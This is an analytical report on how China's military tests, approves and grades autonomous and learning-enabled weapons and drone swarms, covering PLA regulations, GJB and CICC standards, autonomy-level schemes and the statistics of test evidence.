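# How China's military tests and certifies autonomous and learning-enabled systems

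## Why learned behaviour is hard to test, and how the PLA approves equipment

Test and appraisal (试验鉴定) is how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, tests new equipment and decides whether it meets requirements and may enter service. More and more of that equipment is what Chinese writers call intelligent equipment (智能化装备), meaning weapons and military systems that use artificial intelligence to perceive, decide or act. Examples include a reconnaissance drone that identifies vehicles by itself and a group of unmanned boats that divide up a search area. Some of these systems' behaviour comes from training data or from choices they make on the spot, so their designers cannot fully specify it in advance. Brookings' *"AI weapons" in China's military innovation* listed testing among the problems the PLA still had to solve before it could use these weapons, and found that Chinese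 military researchers were starting to debate their safety.

### Fixed criteria and learned behaviour

Testing a conventional weapon is fairly well defined, because the weapon either meets a set criterion or doesn't. New Chinese air-to-air missiles used to have to hit a moving target in eight test shots. The requirement has since risen to 15, and other checks, such as resistance to an electromagnetic pulse, bring the total to around 20, as Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Fifteen shots are not many, but engineers know enough about motors, fins and seekers to infer how a missile will perform between test points, so one that hits at 20 kilometres and at 40 will very probably hit at 30.

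Test results still hold only for conditions similar to those of the test. China Military Online (2021) described an exercise in which the driver of a new amphibious armoured ambulance charged at a ditch about two metres wide because the vehicle was rated to cross wider ones. Days of rain had softened the ground, and the ambulance got stuck. The four simulated casualties waiting for it counted as dead. The failure is easy to explain afterwards, though, because wet soil bears less weight, and a more careful driver could have foreseen it.

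Testers have much less information about how a learned component works than about one built from written rules. A learned component is a part of a system, typically a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data. To build one that recognises tanks, engineers collect thousands of pictures labelled with the right answer, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. The finished network contains no readable rule for what a tank looks like. If most of the tanks in the pictures stood on open sand, the network may have learned to rely on the sand to identify them. It could then pass every trial at a desert range but miss a tank in a wood, and testers would not discover this unless they also ran trials in woods.

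This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Snow or a new camera can cause it. Developers usually test the network on pictures they held back from training, but these come from the same places and seasons as the rest and have the same gaps. The problem is worse for military users than for most, because they have few pictures of an enemy's newest equipment and the enemy has good reason to change how that equipment looks.

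Swarms of unmanned vehicles, which coordinate among themselves to carry out a task, are harder still to test, because vehicles that each behave well alone can behave badly together. For example, if one drone mistakes a barn for a radar and passes the error to its neighbours, a dozen drones may converge on the barn. Engineers call such behaviour emergent because it arises from the vehicles' interactions rather than from any single vehicle's design. Chen, Sun and Wang (2022), in *从无人系统到自主智能无人系统* ("From Unmanned Systems to Autonomous Intelligent Systems"), warned that autonomous components may suddenly drop out, collapse or change their behaviour. They wrote that theorists had made progress on groups of identical agents in laboratory conditions but still needed to understand how and when coordinated clusters form, merge and persist in unstructured surroundings. Their article surveys research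 needs and concerns no particular weapon, but if they are right, successful tests of each vehicle alone, or of a small group indoors, are weak evidence of how the swarm will behave in the field.

### What a run of successes proves

Testers can't try every situation, so they test a sample. Even a sample with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a drone's target recogniser has a fixed chance *p* of failing on any one trial, and it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure. The chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians treat a result as implausible if its chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

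Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or roughly 4,700 if there is one failure. By the exact formula, 15 hits from 15 missile shots rule out only failure rates above about 18%, and the old eight shots ruled out only those above about 31%. Missile testers can accept such small samples because physics and component tests supply much of the remaining evidence. Far less evidence of that kind is available for a neural network.

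Even 3,000 trials without a failure may provide much less evidence than the formula suggests. Suppose testers fly 30 sorties and show the recogniser 100 targets on each. Light, terrain and weather barely change within a sortie, so its 100 results will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 3,000 trials count as only 30 independent ones, and the bound is about 10%.

An adaptive enemy is a bigger problem for the calculation, because the formula assumes that situations occur in use about as often as they did in the trials. A visual pattern that fools the recogniser might occur by chance once in 100,000 views. Testers sampling at random would need about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and might reasonably decide to ignore something so rare. But an opponent who finds the pattern can paint it on every vehicle, which raises the failure rate against that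 opponent to nearly 100%.

The count also applies to only one version of the software. With ordinary code, a tester can often trace which functions a patch affects and repeat only the tests for those functions. Retraining changes parameters throughout a network, so a fix that improves performance in snow may worsen it in the desert. Strictly, *n* resets to zero after each retraining unless the developer can show that the change did not affect the tested behaviour.

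### How the PLA tests and approves equipment

The fundamental rule for testing and assessing Chinese military equipment is a regulation that Xi Jinping signed as chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the top command body of China's armed forces. It has 56 articles in 11 chapters and took effect on 10 February 2022, according to CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022). Grevatt (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, gives its English title as "Regulations on the Test and Appraisal of Military Equipment". The regulation calls for combat-oriented tests throughout the life of the equipment and refers to a trend towards "informatisation and intelligentisation", according to Business Standard's *Chinese president Xi Jinping orders combat testing of military equipment*, which relayed Chinese official media. Neither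 CGTN nor Business Standard mentions any separate provision for learned components. Revised regulations on equipment research, which cover quality control and acceptance procedures, took effect on 1 March 2025, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025).

The CMC's Equipment Development Department issues national military standards, which rank below the regulations and carry the prefix GJB. In an interview with China Military Online (2019), Wang Changqin presented the department's creation as a way to tighten central leadership over equipment work. Two of its standards set out most of the process. GJB 11057-2023 is a glossary for the supervision of procurement contracts (Central Military Commission Equipment Development Department's *装备采购合同监管术语* (2023)). GJB 3206B-2022 covers configuration management, which means controlling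 which exact version of a product exists at each point in its life (Central Military Commission Equipment Development Department's *技术状态管理* (2022)).

| Stage | Who runs it | What it examines | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance test (性能试验) | The maker runs verification tests during development; military test and appraisal bodies then organise the appraisal test | Whether the equipment meets the technical figures in its development requirements, and how it performs at its limits | Configuration qualification (状态鉴定) |
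| Operational test (作战试验) | The military purchasing side organises it; the maker takes part | Effectiveness and suitability in near-combat conditions against an opponent | Fielding approval (列装定型) |
| In-service assessment (在役考核) | The definition names no organiser; the maker takes part | How well the equipment meets the needs of the troops who use and maintain it | A report goes on file |

The two formal decisions are configuration qualification and fielding approval. They are the nearest PLA equivalent of certification, a responsible body's ruling that a system is acceptable for a stated use. After configuration qualification, a small batch can be produced, which also supplies the articles for the operational test. Full production can follow fielding approval. In-service assessment leads to no comparable decision, at least in the standard's flow chart. That matters for learned components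 because distribution shift would be most likely to show during service with ordinary units.

The sequence has exceptions. The configuration standard allows production to begin, with permission, before the approvals are complete, and it provides for approvals that cover only restricted or trial fielding. Some projects stop at configuration qualification and never go through fielding approval. A photograph of a weapon with a PLA unit is therefore poor evidence that the weapon passed every stage.

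It is less clear who signs the approvals. The glossary's definition of fielding approval refers to "prescribed authority and procedures" without naming the body. The glossary also requires a master plan for each programme's tests, which sets the level at which appraisal takes place, so the authority probably varies with the importance of the item. Chan reports in *China's military 'gets final say on weapons' with new combat-readiness rules* that Zhou Chenming, a researcher at the Yuan Wang think tank in Beijing, saw the main purpose of the 2022 regulation as giving the PLA, as the consumer, the final decision. Zhou is an outside analyst, but his reading fits the standards, under which the military side organises the trials that inform both decisions.

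The configuration standard comes close to setting a rule for updates. Its list of changes after fielding approval includes upgrades to the algorithm models in a product's embedded software. It advises treating such an upgrade as a separate development project, which will usually need a targeted configuration qualification but no new fielding approval. This is sensible, but an "algorithm model" could be a ballistic formula as easily as a neural network. "Targeted" also leaves open how much of the old evidence still applies, which is the hard question after retraining. Because the operational test is used to decide fielding approval, an upgraded model that needs no new approval might return to the troops after performance tests alone.

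Software can also change during a trial series. If a fault forces a change, the maker has to follow the change procedure, the testing unit joins the review, and the software change needs its own written record. An analyst with access to those records could at least work out which version each trial tested.

A requirement on closing technical faults is harder to apply to learned components. The glossary defines closing a fault as locating the problem, explaining its mechanism, reproducing it, proving the remedy and looking for the same problem elsewhere. Engineers can do all of this for a broken gearbox. Retraining a neural network may stop a misidentification without anyone learning why it happened, and it is unclear whether a PLA reviewer would accept successful retraining as an explanation of the mechanism.

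### Who writes on testing, and with what authority

Much of the open literature comes from people inside the system: staff of PLA units, military academies and test bases, engineers at defence firms, and researchers at universities with defence laboratories. PLA authors often give a unit number as their affiliation. In *国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示*, Wang (2019) of Unit 91776 reviewed how foreign militaries test electronic-warfare equipment and called for a clearer division of duties among China's testers. In *信息化战争条件下的数字化装备试验发展*, Zhong, Zhang and Wu (2024) of Unit 63966 proposed building digital models of terrain, environment and equipment for operational tests, and improving them through repeated modelling, testing and verification. They tried this on one item of equipment and found it quicker and cheaper than live testing. Test centres also publish with civilian partners. In *基于重要度的改进型装备可靠性鉴定试验优化方法*,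 Dui, Chen and Chen (2016), of Zhengzhou University and the China Ordnance Test Center, worked out how to choose test articles and stresses for reliability trials of improved tanks.

Papers like these are research proposals, so they are good evidence of what informed people think the PLA should do but weak evidence of its actual practice. Even when a test is required, it may not yet be carried out. *美军航天装备作战试验鉴定策略研究及案例分析*, a Chinese study of how the US military tests space equipment, describes operational testing of such equipment as newly required and extremely difficult.

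Group standards are a step firmer. Chinese associations issue them, and they are voluntary, with no legal force of their own. Those numbered T/CICC are published by the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society. A group standard shows little more than that several institutions agreed on a text, because so many are published. SESEC's *Annual Report on Standardization Development in China (2022)* (2023) counts 17,675 published in 2022 alone.

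GJB standards carry more weight. The State Council and Central Military Commission's *军用标准化管理办法* (1984) made military standards the common technical basis for defence research, production, use and maintenance. In both of its approval decisions, the PLA assesses equipment against the relevant standards as well as the equipment's own development requirements. Many GJB standards are not public, and those that are mix requirements with advice. Of the nine annexes to the configuration standard, for example, only the one that classifies changes is normative, and the other eight are for information. Industry also helps draft the standards. Chengdu Aircraft Industry Group, a fighter manufacturer, helped write the configuration standard.

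Only an approval decision, which covers one item in one configuration, counts as certification. These decisions seldom become public. Brookings concluded that outsiders could not say with high confidence whether, when or to what extent the PLA had fielded weapons with greater autonomy.

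## Grading how autonomous a system is

Before the PLA can test an autonomous system against its requirements, someone has to specify how much the system must do without human help. An autonomy level is a grade for how much a system does by itself, on what tasks and in what conditions. A purchaser might require a drone that replans its own route when it detects a new radar, which is a higher level than following waypoints. Evaluators can use the same scale to compare prototypes and choose tests. They would learn little about a drone that only follows waypoints by staging a battle with jamming and many vehicles.

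Li, Tang and colleagues gave much the same reasons in *Autonomy Evaluation Methods for the Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (2015). They wanted grading to expose a vehicle's weaknesses while its developers were still arguing for the project, and later to show whether the finished vehicle matched its design figures. Li worked at the PLA University of Science and Technology.

### The American framework

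Chinese authors mostly build on or dispute an American framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), which a working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began in 2003. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) explains the main idea with a washing machine, which needs no human help during a cycle but which nobody would call highly autonomous. ALFUS therefore scores a system on the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its environment and its independence from humans. Strictly, the autonomy level is the score for human independence, and the other two scores give its context.

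Each axis has several metrics. The metrics for human independence include the share of mission time in which an operator intervenes and the share of the plan that people wrote beforehand. Those for mission complexity include the number of subtasks, the number of vehicles, and how much replanning the mission requires. For the environment, the group proposed dividing the number of possible moves by the number that would serve the robot's task. In an open field every move would serve, so the ratio is 1. If a robot among rubble has 20 possible directions and only four are passable, the ratio is 5.

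To grade a system, evaluators break a mission into subtasks, score each subtask on the metrics and average the scores up to the level of the whole mission. The group's reference table runs from level 0, remote control, to level 10, where human involvement is close to zero. At level 1 a person makes the decisions, sets waypoints and is busy with the vehicle 66–95% of the time. At level 4 the person approves the vehicle's decisions and is busy 36–65% of the time. At level 7 the person only sets strategic goals and is busy 6–35% of the time.

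The group doubted that one number combining all three axes would be useful. It had not agreed on weights for the metrics, and told users to give each one a weight of 0 or 1 for now. But its own worked example gave scores of 6 and 8 weights of 1 and 1.2. The group divided the weighted total by the number of metrics and got 7.8. A weighted average normally divides by the sum of the weights, which would give 7.1.

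Huang and colleagues also saw that averaging scores could mislead. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly can't carry out sophisticated tactics, even with good tactical software, so they suggested taking the lower of the two scores in such cases. They did not resolve how much a small change in the inputs would change a grade. NIST no longer updates its *Autonomy Levels For Unmanned Systems* project page (2010), and Chinese researchers have had to deal with these problems themselves.

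### Ground vehicles

Li and colleagues adopted the ALFUS definition of autonomy but objected that its axes overlap. Rubble, for example, makes both the environment and a search mission harder, so an evaluator who adds the two scores may count the same difficulty twice. The group reviewed the alternatives but set no levels of its own. One alternative was a "cobweb" model, in which any number of axes radiate from a centre, each with nine levels of technical maturity. Connecting a vehicle's levels across the axes forms a web, which is lopsided if the vehicle has good navigation but poor perception.

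Another method they reviewed, first proposed for underwater vehicles, calculates autonomy directly:

A = *C* × (*S*_C / *E*)^(−*i*) × (*S*_T / *T*)^(−*j*)

Here *C* is the complexity of the task, *S*_C / *E* is the ratio of the operator's control input to the total information involved, and *S*_T / *T* is the share of the task time spent on control. Autonomy rises as the operator does less. The evaluator chooses the exponents *i* and *j* in advance. Halving the time the operator spends on control doubles the vehicle's autonomy score if *j* is 1 and quadruples it if *j* is 2.

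Another group, centred on the Beijing Institute of Technology, began with competitions for driverless vehicles, where judges usually scored whether a vehicle finished its tasks. Sun, Tao and colleagues (2013), in *The Fuzzy-AHP Evaluation Method for Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, pointed out that this encourages teams to avoid risks, which may win the contest without advancing the technology. They proposed scoring perception and decision-making as well, and tried the method on China's Future Challenge 2011.

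Their method is "fuzzy" in that a performance can belong partly to two grades. For instance, a judge might rate a vehicle's lane-keeping as 70% "good" and 30% "fair". The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) then turns experts' comparisons into weights that determine how much lane-keeping counts. In *Evaluation of the intelligent behaviors of unmanned ground vehicles*, Sun, Xiong and Chen (2014) replaced AHP with an extended version because experts' comparisons often contradict one another and evaluators had to correct them by trial and error. They applied the extended version to the same competition.

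*Test and evaluation of autonomous ground vehicles* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2014) describes a system from this group that scores individual modules as well as the whole vehicle, so the parts of the grade can be seen separately. A later proposal, *Research on an Intelligent Behavior Evaluation System for Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2018), arranges the tests in stages from simple to complex, linking a vehicle's level to the choice of its next test.

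### Drones

Chinese work on grading drone autonomy dates back to at least 2011, when Chen, Wei and colleagues at Beihang University and the state aircraft maker AVIC published *无人机自主控制等级及其系统结构研究*, a study of autonomous control levels. A defence laboratory fund paid for part of the study. In 2023, Chang, Wang and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University compared Chinese and foreign methods in *Review of UAV Autonomous Grade Evaluation* and still found difficulties in choosing indicators and combining them.

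Yan and Liu (2023), both then at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, proposed a much more specific scheme for ground-attack drones in *基于组合赋权的对地攻击无人机自主能力云模型评价*. They complained that ALFUS and similar scales follow the development of technology and pay too little attention to whether a drone can carry out a given mission, so their own five levels start from the mission.

| Level | Score | Mission | Planning | Handling of faults |
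|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25 | One drone, simple planned task | Carries out a pre-programmed plan | Reports its status |
| II | Above 25, to 50 | One drone, complex planned task | Adapts the plan to its flight state | Diagnoses and isolates faults in real time |
| III | Above 50, to 75 | One drone, planning in real time | Replans its route | Repairs simple faults |
| IV | Above 75, to 90 | Several drones cooperating | A lead drone assigns tactical decisions | Predicts and tolerates faults |
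| V | Above 90, to 100 | Fully autonomous swarm | The swarm shares strategic decisions | Diagnoses the group and resolves conflicts |

Yan and Liu regarded the first three levels as a description of existing drones and the top two as reasonable projections. They based the score on 19 indicators grouped under perception, planning, combat execution, safety management and learning. Like ALFUS, the scale gives higher grades for harder missions, but it drops ALFUS's separate axis for human independence, and none of the 19 indicators measures how often an operator steps in. They wrote that the final decision belongs to people even at level V. Level IV begins with cooperation between drones, so the scale also has no obvious place for a single drone with excellent judgement.

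In a trial of the scheme, three unnamed drones scored 63.0, 31.8 and 18.9, which put them at levels III, II and I. The lowest-scoring drone's dimensions, weight and speed match those published for the American MQ-1 Predator. Fifteen specialists supplied the ratings used to grade the top drone. Two other calculation methods ranked the three drones in the same order. The trial shows that the arithmetic puts drones in a plausible order, but not that a drone's level predicts how it will behave in flight.

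Liu, Dou and Wang (2024), engineers at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, recommended in *无人机自主性评估架构发展综述* an assessment framework for future Chinese air combat that covers each stage of a fight and has separate views for "engineers" and "combatants". An engineer may want to know how quickly the planning software finds a route, while an operator wants to know whether the drone will break off an attack when told to. A similar idea had already appeared in the United States. Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022), in *Beyond Pixie Dust*, offered a framework for autonomy in unmanned aircraft, and their magazine article of the same name, translated in a Taiwanese defence journal, drew five levels from the views of warfighters and engineers. It is unknown whether the Shenyang engineers took the idea from there.

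### From experts' comparisons to a grade

All the schemes that produce a score need weights, and the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) is a common way to get them. Experts find it hard to assign a weight directly, such as 49% for perception, so in AHP they only compare two abilities at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (far more important).

Suppose an expert judges perception twice as important as either planning or control, and planning twice as important as control. The evaluator enters each judgement in a table and its reciprocal in the mirror-image cell. Each weight is the geometric mean of a row (here the cube root of the product of its three entries) divided by the sum of all the row means.

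| | Perception | Planning | Control | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.59 | 0.49 |
| Planning | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Control | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

The expert's ratings are slightly inconsistent. If perception is worth twice planning and planning twice control, perception should be worth four times control, but the expert rated it at twice. The consistency check measures the size of this inconsistency. For a perfectly consistent table of *n* abilities, the largest eigenvalue λ equals *n*, and inconsistency makes it larger. Here λ is 3.054, so the consistency index, (λ − *n*)/(*n* − 1), is 0.027. The evaluator divides this by the average index for random tables of the same size, about 0.58 for three abilities, and gets 0.046. By convention anything below 0.1 is acceptable, so the evaluator can use these weights.

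Now suppose a drone scores 0.9 for perception, 0.6 for planning and 0.8 for control. These are invented figures, and the pass mark is 0.75. With the weights rounded to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the drone gets:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.79

A second expert cares most about planning and prefers weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.72

With the same test results, the drone passes under one expert and fails under the other. A pass mark of 0.75 is realistic. *无人系统协同感知、决策与控制 效能评估* (2025), a voluntary CICC standard (T/CICC 02007-2025), uses the same value as the boundary of its top effectiveness grade for groups of unmanned vehicles.

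Yan and Liu changed the method to avoid repeated consistency checks. They take the logarithm of every judgement, average the logarithms along each row and rebuild the table from the averages. The rebuilt table is always perfectly consistent. This saves work but hides contradictions that an evaluator ought to see. Suppose an expert says that perception is twice as important as planning, planning twice as important as control, and control twice as important as perception. The ordinary check gives a ratio of 0.43, more than four times the limit, and the evaluator would ask the expert to reconsider. Yan and Liu's version turns the same answers into three equal weights, with which the drone scores 0.77 and passes.

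To rely less on opinion, they combined the experts' weights with weights calculated from data by the entropy method, which gives more weight to indicators on which the sampled drones differ most. The learning indicators together get 14% of the weight from the experts, 27% from the data and 24% when the two are combined. Environmental perception gets 7% from the experts and 2% from the data. The data weights are less subjective, but they measure variation, not importance. If every drone in the sample resists jamming equally badly, the method gives jamming resistance less weight, even though it may be the most important thing to know about them.

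### What a grade leaves out

A high grade does not mean that a system is safe or reliable. In Yan and Liu's scheme, the two safety-management indicators, for monitoring faults and for resisting jamming and deception, carry 12% of the combined weight. A drone that scored zero on both but perfectly on everything else would still get 88, well inside level IV. The grade also does not include a failure rate, so a drone that replans its route well on nine flights and crashes on the tenth would still count as having demonstrated real-time planning.

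Rewarding learning makes this worse. A drone that keeps learning in service earns a higher grade, and at level V it is expected to learn by itself. Because retraining weakens the evidence from earlier trials, the test results of the highest-graded drones may go out of date fastest.

A single number also doesn't show which tasks and conditions it covers. Li and colleagues recount how Navlab 5, a test vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University, crossed North America in 1995 and covered 2,797 of 2,840 miles autonomously. That figure covers only steering, because people worked the brake and throttle, yet it looks close to full independence on the ALFUS measure of operator time. Huang and colleagues gave the example of three sets of scores on the three axes that each add up to 15: 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6. The last set could describe a complex mission on easy ground, and its total doesn't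 indicate how the vehicle would manage on bad ground.

Defenders of weighted grades can reasonably reply that purchasers have to trade one ability against another anyway, and that written weights at least let others see and dispute the trade. Evaluators can also vary the weights to see whether the result changes. *A Multi Criteria Decision Making Approach for Equipment Evaluation*, which ranks unmanned combat aircraft with AHP weights, includes a sensitivity analysis for this purpose. No choice of weights could move the score of Yan and Liu's best drone out of level III, because its average ratings on the 19 indicators all lie between 55.6 and 72.4.

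The reply works for a drone like that one, whose abilities are all of a similar standard. It is much weaker for the invented drone above, which is good at perception but poor at planning, so its score can range from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the weights. Learned systems are often uneven in this way. A minimum score for each critical ability would protect a purchaser better than an average. If that minimum were 0.75, the invented drone would fail on planning whatever the weights. The Chinese standards include some of this thinking. T/CICC 02007-2025 mentions 0.8 as a typical minimum for correct threat assessment before a system goes into combat.

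### Whether any level is official

The autonomy requirements in *无人系统协同感知、决策与控制 总体架构* (2025), another voluntary CICC standard, contain no levels at all. Universities and companies drafted this standard, T/CICC 02002-2025, which sets out an overall architecture for unmanned systems that work together. Its clause on autonomy has three requirements:

- The system should handle a whole task by itself, which includes breaking down the goal, allocating resources, assessing risk as it goes and drawing up contingency plans.
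- A vehicle that loses its network connection should be able to carry out preset tasks using its own stored knowledge and sensors.
- The system should detect its own hardware and software faults and switch to backups.

These requirements are sensible but too vague for a tester to pass or fail a drone on them. The clause does not specify how long a disconnected vehicle must keep working, how hard its task should be or how often it may fail. If one drone finished a two-hour search after losing contact and another only flew home, the makers of both could claim to comply. The standard does cover reliability and safety in separate clauses, so a developer who follows it can't present autonomy as a substitute for either.

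No public GJB or Chinese national standard appears to define autonomy levels for military systems, though an unpublished GJB standard may. The open literature suggests that no scale had won general acceptance by 2024, when Liu, Dou and Wang still recommended that China build a framework suited to its own needs. Yan and Liu's five levels are a research proposal, and there is no public evidence that the PLA has used them to approve a drone. A "level IV" in a Chinese paper or brochure therefore means little unless the author names the scale.

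## Measuring swarms and teams of unmanned systems

The top two levels on Yan and Liu's autonomy scale are for drones that cooperate, but a level doesn't show how well they cooperate. Testers have to run the drones together to find that out.

Research on detecting stealth aircraft shows why a swarm needs to be tested as a group. A stealth aircraft scatters much of a radar signal away from the transmitter, so a receiver somewhere else may pick up what the transmitter misses. In *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2020) describe their earlier work on groups of aircraft that divide transmitting and receiving between them. Detection depended heavily on the distances and angles between transmitters and receivers, and one transmitter usually worked well with four receivers. Testing one of these aircraft alone would reveal almost nothing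 about these effects. Liang's team, at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, regards such emergence as the whole purpose of a swarm, which should create a new ability or transform an existing one.

Drones can also fail together. Suppose a search succeeds if at least eight of ten drones finish, and each drone has a 95% chance of finishing. If the drones fail independently, the search succeeds 98.8% of the time. If the only cause of failure is an error in a shared map that stops all ten at once, the figure falls to 95%. Testing drones one at a time measures each drone's chance of finishing but doesn't show whether their failures share a cause.

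Swarm trials are also hard to repeat. If a gust delays one drone by a second, its neighbour can take over its target and the rest rearrange themselves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) name this as a basic difficulty in *Research on Theoretical Framework of Simulative Experiment Evalution for Intelligent Unmanned Swarm*, and add that results from one trial don't generalise to others. They divide experiments into four kinds, covering the technology, the equipment, the swarm and the "system of systems", the larger force in which the swarm fights.

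A swarm takes many more flights to test than a single drone. A trial with 20 drones takes 20 flights but provides only one observation of the swarm. Twenty successful trials would take 400 flights and, by the formula for failure-free trials, rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

### What researchers propose to measure

Liang and colleagues would evaluate a swarm's communication network, its algorithms and its combat ability. For algorithms, they want testers to establish where each one works, where it doesn't and which inputs make it fail. For networks, they offer a formula. Each drone has an influence, which combines its number of connections with the efficiency the network would lose without it. Dividing by the total gives each drone a share *S*_i, and the network's resistance to attack is:

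D = −Σ *S*_i ln *S*_i

*D* is highest when every drone matters equally, because an enemy then gains nothing by choosing targets carefully. The team generated two networks of 100 randomly placed drones, which scored 4.409 and 4.486 out of a possible 4.605 (ln 100). When the simulation removed drones, at random or deliberately, more of the remaining drones stayed connected in the higher-scoring network.

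A test on two networks is limited, though, and *D* can mislead. In a ring of 100 drones, where each connects only to its two neighbours, all have equal influence and *D* takes its maximum value. It takes the same value if every drone connects directly to every other. But shooting down two drones can split the ring in half, whereas no losses can split the fully connected network.

*Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation* (Zhao, Yu et al., 2024) groups indicators from earlier studies under perception, analysis, decision and action. Perception includes the share of an area the swarm covers, the number of false tracks and the delay before information arrives. Action includes the time the drones take to assemble, their position errors, the share that survive and the share of targets they destroy. Analysis has only one entry, on target-detection algorithms,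 although working out what the enemy is doing is one of the harder tasks a swarm might face.

Wang Jingyu, Jiang and colleagues argued in *基于任务可靠性的无人集群作战试验方案设计* (2025) that lists of indicators capture emergence poorly. The team, mostly from the National University of Defense Technology, preferred one overall measure, mission reliability, which is the probability that a swarm completes its task in given conditions. They used it to plan a simulated operational test over an area of 16 by 20 kilometres, divided into strips. A strip is successfully reconnoitred if at least one drone sent there succeeds, so the strip's reliability is 1 minus the product of the drones' probabilities of failure. The reliability for the whole area is the product of the strips' reliabilities and a factor for the reliability of the communications equipment.

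This calculation treats the drones as independent and, as Wang Jingyu and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out communication between them, so it can reflect little of the emergence the researchers wanted to capture. A worse problem is that it gives a strip with no drones a reliability of 1. Under their two leading plans, each with an overall reliability of about 0.99, all 21 reconnaissance drones go to the ground around one anti-aircraft gun and none go to the strips that contain the three targets.

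More recently, *基于优化XGBoost的无人机集群作战效能评估及分析* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposed scoring a swarm's combat effectiveness with a machine-learning model and estimating how much each input contributed to the score. This approach may handle large amounts of data better, but testers would have to validate the model as well as the swarm.

Chinese specialists report that China lacks settled methods for testing swarms. In 2020 Liang and colleagues described Chinese research on evaluating swarms' cooperative combat ability as practically non-existent. They found no established theory, no standards, no general-purpose test environment and no accepted way to assess how well vehicles fight together. Institutions were building separate demonstrations for particular algorithms and duplicating each other's work. He, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Comprehensive Test Standard for UAV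 Swarm*, still found the test requirements and methods unsettled. They proposed a family of standards, including a specific test for emergence. People who propose standards have some reason to exaggerate the need for them, but these two accounts agree and come from different kinds of institution, an air force university and an aviation standards institute.

Zhao and colleagues list Chinese flights of 67, 119 and 200 fixed-wing drones in 2016 and 2017, and a 2018 exercise with 56 unmanned boats. These showed that large groups could launch, assemble and hold formation, but they did not measure how often the groups would complete a mission against an opponent.

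### A three-stage test

In September 2025 CICC issued a voluntary standard that fills part of the gap. CICC's *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025), numbered T/CICC 02008-2025, covers testing for groups of unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. Testing proceeds in three stages, whereas in parallel testing real and virtual trials run together. The test of replanning during a mission shows how the stages differ:

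1. **Digital simulation.** Everything is virtual. The testers introduce a sudden obstacle, a failed sensor or a new target, and record how long the software takes to produce a new plan and how good the plan is.
2. **Hardware-in-the-loop test.** The same software runs on the vehicle's real computer, which receives simulated sensor failures and communication breaks. The testers also record the load on the processor and memory.
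3. **Physical trial.** Several real vehicles patrol together, and the testers spring a surprise on them partway through. A precise positioning system records where the vehicles actually go.

Each stage ends with a report and a review that the swarm must pass before moving to the next stage. This is a sensible way to find the less expensive faults first. The final report must also compare results across the stages, which could reveal a poor simulator. If a swarm finds 95% of targets in simulation and 70% in the field, the testers should stop trusting the simulated figure. But T/CICC 02008-2025 doesn't name the reviewers or give any criteria for passing.

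Tests should be possible with groups of 2–8, 9–20 and more than 20 vehicles, and should cover communication delays from 50 milliseconds to 2 seconds, loss of satellite navigation and vehicles dropping out of the network. They must include at least clear weather by day, rain at dusk and fog at night. The airspace must measure at least 2 by 2 kilometres and reach up to 500 metres, and the ground should include hills, woods and a mock town.

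Some of these minimums are low. Wang Jingyu and colleagues assumed that reconnaissance drones fly at 200 kilometres an hour, and a drone at that speed would cross the 2-kilometre range in 36 seconds. The weather combinations also make failures hard to diagnose. If a swarm copes with a clear day but fails in rain at dusk, the testers can't tell whether the rain or the poor light caused the failure. Testing each kind of weather in each kind of light would take nine combinations instead of three.

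Group size is another difficulty. Eight vehicles form 28 pairs, 20 form 190 and 200 form 19,900, so a successful trial with 21 vehicles is little evidence that one with 200 would succeed, although both fall in the standard's top category. He and colleagues call anything below 64 drones a small swarm and reserve "very large" for more than 512. A swarm of 30 drones would therefore be in the standard's top category but in their lowest.

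There is limited evidence that the standard has military status. Its 16 drafting organisations include the China Flight Test Establishment, a state flight-test centre, and an agricultural company from Qiandao Lake. For temperature, humidity, vibration and electromagnetic compatibility, the standard relies on national standards for light and small civil drones, and it cites no military (GJB) standard. However, its tests also cover electronic jamming and enemy intent, which have little relevance to agricultural drones. The flight-test centre's involvement shows that people with relevant experience contributed, but not that the PLA would accept the results when deciding whether to approve a swarm.

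### How the scores work

Most of the formulas are in CICC's evaluation standard, T/CICC 02007-2025, while the test standard specifies what to record. The main measures are simple ratios and times.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Correct threat levels ÷ all threat levels assigned |
| Intent recognition | Correct answers ÷ all true intents (02007) or all attempts (02008) |
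| Replanning quality | Score of the new plan ÷ score of the original or a reference plan |
| Replanning time | Time from the trigger to the new plan |
| Replanning adaptability | Tasks completed despite a surprise ÷ number of surprises |
| Network reconstruction | Working links after a failure ÷ greatest possible number |
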